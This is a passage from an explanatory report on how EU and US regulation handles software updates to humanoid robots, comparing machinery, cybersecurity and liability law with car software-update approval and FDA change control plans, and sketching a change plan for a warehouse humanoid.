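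A single law for the whole robot makes sense because the danger usually comes from how the neural network, the body and the workplace interact. Makers can show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI by following harmonised standards written for the AI Act. This option lasts until the Commission recognises standards or adopts its own specifications on the subject under the Machinery Regulation.

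### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation sets no minimum period for which makers must keep sending updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act does for most products that connect to a network or another device. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's duties apply, makers must provide free fixes for security weaknesses for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Since September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness. This reporting duty wouldn't cover a weakness like those in Unitree's robots if researchers had demonstrated it but nobody was known to have used it in an attack.

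Makers must deliver security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible. This lets a humanoid's owner close a security gap without accepting a new gait. The act also calls for automatic installation by default where appropriate, with a way to opt out or postpone. A biped needs the option to postpone because it can't restart its balance software while standing.

The Cyber Resilience Act separately defines a substantial modification as a change that affects compliance with its security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. An update can therefore be substantial under one law and not under the other. According to the act's recitals, reproduced on the website SpringLex (2024), new functions often give attackers more ways in, for instance when an update adds a new kind of input. Cloud commands for a whole group of robots, like those in the Bumi update, could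 be an example. The same definition applies whether the maker sends the function separately or with a security fix. The faster gait, by contrast, could fall under the Machinery Regulation's definition without creating any new security risk.

An update that only fixes security flaws is normally not a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act. But it can still make a humanoid take longer to stop, so the maker should measure the stopping time after these updates too.

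### Who pays when an update injures someone?

If an update causes an injury, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to claim compensation from the maker. It covers products that enter the market after a cut-off date in December 2026, and the previous directive still covers older products. Each member state has to write the new directive into national law, so a claimant should check the exact date and wording in that law.

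As before, the injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Under the old rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That defence fitted the case of a robot that left the factory in good order and became dangerous through an update a year later. The new directive's main change is to remove this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under the maker's control.

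The same applies if the maker fails to send an update that the product needs to stay safe. In the earlier example of a humanoid that swings an elbow at head height, the maker could be liable for leaving the fault in place, and also for a hasty correction that makes the robot fall. This gives the maker a reason to test a correction quickly rather than wait. If an owner refuses a safety update and gets hurt, a court may reduce the owner's compensation, but an injured visiting child isn't responsible for the owner's choice.

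The directive also treats software as a product, so the company that sold the knife model to a private owner could be liable for a defect in it, even if the Machinery Regulation required nobody to reassess the robot. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Many of these cases could depend on the maker's records. A court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. But the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep decision data for only one year, while an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. By the time a case begins, the maker may no longer have the data needed to explain why the robot moved.

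## How do cars and medical devices handle updates?

EU machinery law is not entirely clear about when an updated robot needs a new assessment. The rules on this question are more settled for cars and medical software. A carmaker needs an audited process for all its updates, and the maker of a medical device can ask the regulator to approve certain changes in advance.

### Cars: an audited process and a number for each approval

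In the EU, each new model of car needs type approval from an authority before it goes on sale. Separate UN regulations cover subjects such as steering and braking, and UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. Its original version took effect on 22 January 2021 (UN, 2021). According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's vehicle approval authority, the VCA, new models in the EU have had to comply since July 2024. The requirement has also applied since July 2026 to all new complete vehicles whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics.

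The authority examines the maker as well as the car. Each maker needs a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. Auditors review these procedures and conduct interviews. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance or withdraw the certificate at any time.

For every update, a vehicle maker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it passed its tests. The maker must also consider whether the test results behind the approval still cover the vehicle. Test results from before the update would no longer have covered the humanoid whose stopping time rose from 0.8 to 1.2 s, but EU machinery law might not count that update as a substantial modification.

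A software identification number links each approval to the software it covers. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79. The number starts with "RX79", followed by the maker's code for that version of the steering software. If a change requires a new or extended approval, the number changes. The maker keeps a register of the software versions and checksums for each number, and an inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port.

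The UN text also covers installation. The car must have enough power to complete the update and, if it fails, to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If updating while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during the update. If someone must recalibrate a sensor afterwards, the update may proceed only with a qualified person present or in control of the update. Most of these rules would suit a humanoid, although a biped's safe state would have to be a posture it can hold without power.

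According to the *UN R156* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation in November 2025, with no votes against. The amendments update the provisions on identification numbers, which were optional in the original text. They probably took effect on 4 June 2026, as an amendment to another regulation from the same session did. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that proposals from 2026 would add software identification to the braking and steering regulations.

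The maker decides whether an update affects an approval, so oversight relies heavily on the maker's judgement. Splitting oversight between authorities can weaken it further. Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified the update system and another approved the vehicle.

### Medical devices: approval before the change exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application for each one. The FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025, after a draft in 2023 and a first final version in December 2024.

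According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but a maker can use the shortcut only for changes that stay within its authorised plan. Other changes may still need a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones do, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

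*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to make sure that a good average didn't hide a decline in one group.

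The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI-based devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. That figure includes devices without a plan, so it doesn't show how widely makers use such plans.

### Why a remote fix can be a recall

US vehicle law adds a check after release. A maker that finds that a vehicle poses an unreasonable safety risk or breaks a safety standard must notify the road safety regulator NHTSA and correct the problem. Stanford CIS (2024) explains that a software update sent to fix such a problem is legally a recall, even if no car goes to a workshop. An update that only adds a game to the car's screen is not a recall.

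NHTSA then publishes the recall, and the maker must report on its progress. The maker must also notify owners by first-class mail, even if every car already has the fix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers*. The public can therefore count software defects, such as the one in Tesla's 2021 update, alongside mechanical ones. NHTSA recorded 894 vehicle safety recalls in 2023, according to ABC News' *Edmunds*.

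Critics object to calling a remote update a "recall". *Tesla OTA software update gets blown way out of proportion* calls the word "highly misleading" for a remote change to the driver assistance in two million cars, because headlines suggested that owners had to return them. NHTSA partly addressed this objection in December 2024, when it distinguished a remote recall from a physical one for the first time, in a case involving nearly 700,000 Teslas, according to Dealership Guy's *Latest Tesla software update sees key change to recall reporting* (2024). Manufacturers must still report remote recalls.

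That duty matters because fixes can fail or miss some vehicles. *Potentially deadly automotive software* describes a carmaker that believed it had corrected the software for a windscreen heater that could start a fire. More than three years later, a car developed the fault, and the maker found that it had missed 19 vehicles. Separately, Ford needed three rounds of fixes for a reversing camera.

Comparable reporting rules for humanoids cover only household robots, so a maker that corrects a dangerous gait in a fleet of warehouse robots may not have to tell any American agency.

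### A draft change plan for a humanoid

Suppose a humanoid moves closed boxes of up to 5 kg in one warehouse, behind a light curtain positioned on the assumption that the robot stops within 0.8 s. A change plan that follows the FDA's approach would first sort the possible updates.

| Change | Under the plan | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| New grasp for the same boxes, within the existing speed and force limits | allowed | grasp tests for each type of box; stops from the new postures |
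| Retrained task model for the same work | allowed | the same tests, plus tests of all older skills |
| New balancing controller | allowed only with new stopping tests | 3,000 stops without a fall, none longer than 0.8 s |
| Speed, force or distance settings; safety firmware | not allowed | new assessment |
| Knives, open containers, stairs or work among the public | not allowed | new assessment |

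The new grasp needs stopping tests too, because a change in posture can affect whether the robot stops safely. Even 3,000 stops without a fall or an overrun are far too few to show PL d, so the barrier would have to stay.

The plan also needs limits for ordinary mistakes such as dropped boxes. Suppose the approved version drops 2% of boxes, and the maker has to show with 95% confidence that a new version's drop rate is less than one percentage point higher. If both versions are equally good, testing each on about 2,400 grasps gives the new one an 80% chance of passing.

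Testing each type of box separately, as Fibresolve's maker did with groups of patients, takes many more grasps. With ten types and 2,400 grasps for each, an equally good version would pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 5,200 grasps per type and version. Ten robots each making one grasp a minute would need 87 hours per version, which is feasible for a monthly update but covers only one skill.

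The plan should require comparing each new version with the approved one, not with the previous release. If each monthly update were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, the drop rate could rise from 2% to 14% in a year without any update failing its test.

The plan could use the same criteria for withdrawal as for a staged release, such as a single fall near a person or one stop that takes longer than 0.8 s. It should also set a deadline, such as having every affected robot seated and powered off within an hour. The maker then has to confirm the version on each robot so that none is missed, as the 19 cars were. A robot that is offline should not start until it has checked that its version is still permitted.

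Some changes that invalidate the tests don't involve an update. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists recalibrated sensors, different payloads, network changes and new users among the changes that need an impact analysis. The plan should lapse if the warehouse starts admitting customers, even when the software stays the same.

### What does not transfer to a general-purpose robot

Fibresolve answers one medical question, and a maker can define in advance what a correct answer is. A general-purpose humanoid has no comparable intended use. A plan that allows "new household skills" would allow almost anything, while one limited to boxes of up to 5 kg would rule out much of what makes the robot attractive. A maker could write a separate plan for each job, starting with warehouses, but the robot would then need a safety function or a physical barrier to keep it within that job, because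 an instruction to the learned model wouldn't be enough.

The test set is a harder problem. A diagnostic program's output doesn't alter the patient's scan, so a maker can run the same stored scans through each new version. But a robot's movements change what happens next, so each version needs new trials. These trials have no agreed set of tasks, and a maker that designs its own test can train for it. An outside laboratory could keep some of the objects and room layouts secret, but someone would have to pay for the testing and decide what counts as a pass.

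Cars are a closer comparison because they also encounter situations that nobody has listed in advance. But UN Regulation No. 156 links software to existing approvals, each with its own requirements and tests, and a humanoid has no approved stopping or balancing function to link its software to. Test methods for balancing robots would help more than another rule on updates.

Both systems also depend on an outside authority, whereas most humanoid makers in the EU may assess their robots themselves. A maker could therefore write its own plan, approve it and then judge whether an update fits. It would have a reason to write the plan broadly, since a change planned before the sale doesn't count as a substantial modification. A written plan with measured limits would still give a court or a customer something to check. Until an authority takes on the task, a large customer could require a testing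 company's review of the plan before signing the purchase contract.

### Proposals for robots

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, makes the clearest proposal for applying the FDA's idea to robots. It would measure changes against a "pre-approved change envelope", because a version number soon becomes uninformative when a robot keeps learning. The draft doesn't specify what the envelope would contain for any particular robot.

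Their broader method treats the approved behaviour as a region B and the robot's current state as a point S(t). The robot complies as long as the distance between them,

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B),

is zero or within a set margin. If B includes all stops of up to 0.8 s, a stop of 0.9 s lies 0.1 s outside it. The difficulty is combining this with, say, a contact force that is 5 N too high. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can compute Δ as a single number today, and that they have neither tested the method nor set any thresholds.

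Two of their rules would still be useful in a simpler plan. The first is that evidence of worse behaviour restricts the robot automatically, but better results never extend its permissions without human review, since they may only reflect easier work. The second is that withdrawing permission doesn't mean cutting the power, because a robot moving a patient into a wheelchair, for example, first has to bring the patient to a supported position.

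Their earlier proposal, *ARC*, is closer to current practice. In its care-home example, a meal-delivery robot changes its behaviour only through numbered releases that have passed regression tests. The robot loses its permission to work when its operating data no longer support that permission.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) also argues for approving updates rather than individual actions. It finds no clear way in existing standards to recertify a robot as it changes, and no agreed way to audit a change afterwards. It suggests keeping changes outside the main weights where possible, for example in an adapter (a small add-on network). An auditor could then see exactly what the maker added. But an active adapter can still alter every movement the robot makes, so it needs the same stopping tests.

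Other proposals focus on who would give the approval. *Embodied AI* (2025) proposes that national bodies certify embodied AI systems before public use and audit their makers. This would supply the missing authority, but the paper leaves the design of the tests to future work with technical experts. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) proposed "dynamic certification", with a delivery robot as its example. Testers would build scenarios in which the robot is likely to fail, and the certificate would change as they learned more about the robot.

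One objection to all these schemes is that they slow down urgent corrections. A change plan can avoid most of the delay by letting the maker switch off a skill or lower a speed limit at once, provided the robot can still balance and stop safely. A corrected balancing controller would still have to pass its stopping tests before release, and the affected robots would have to stay off until then.
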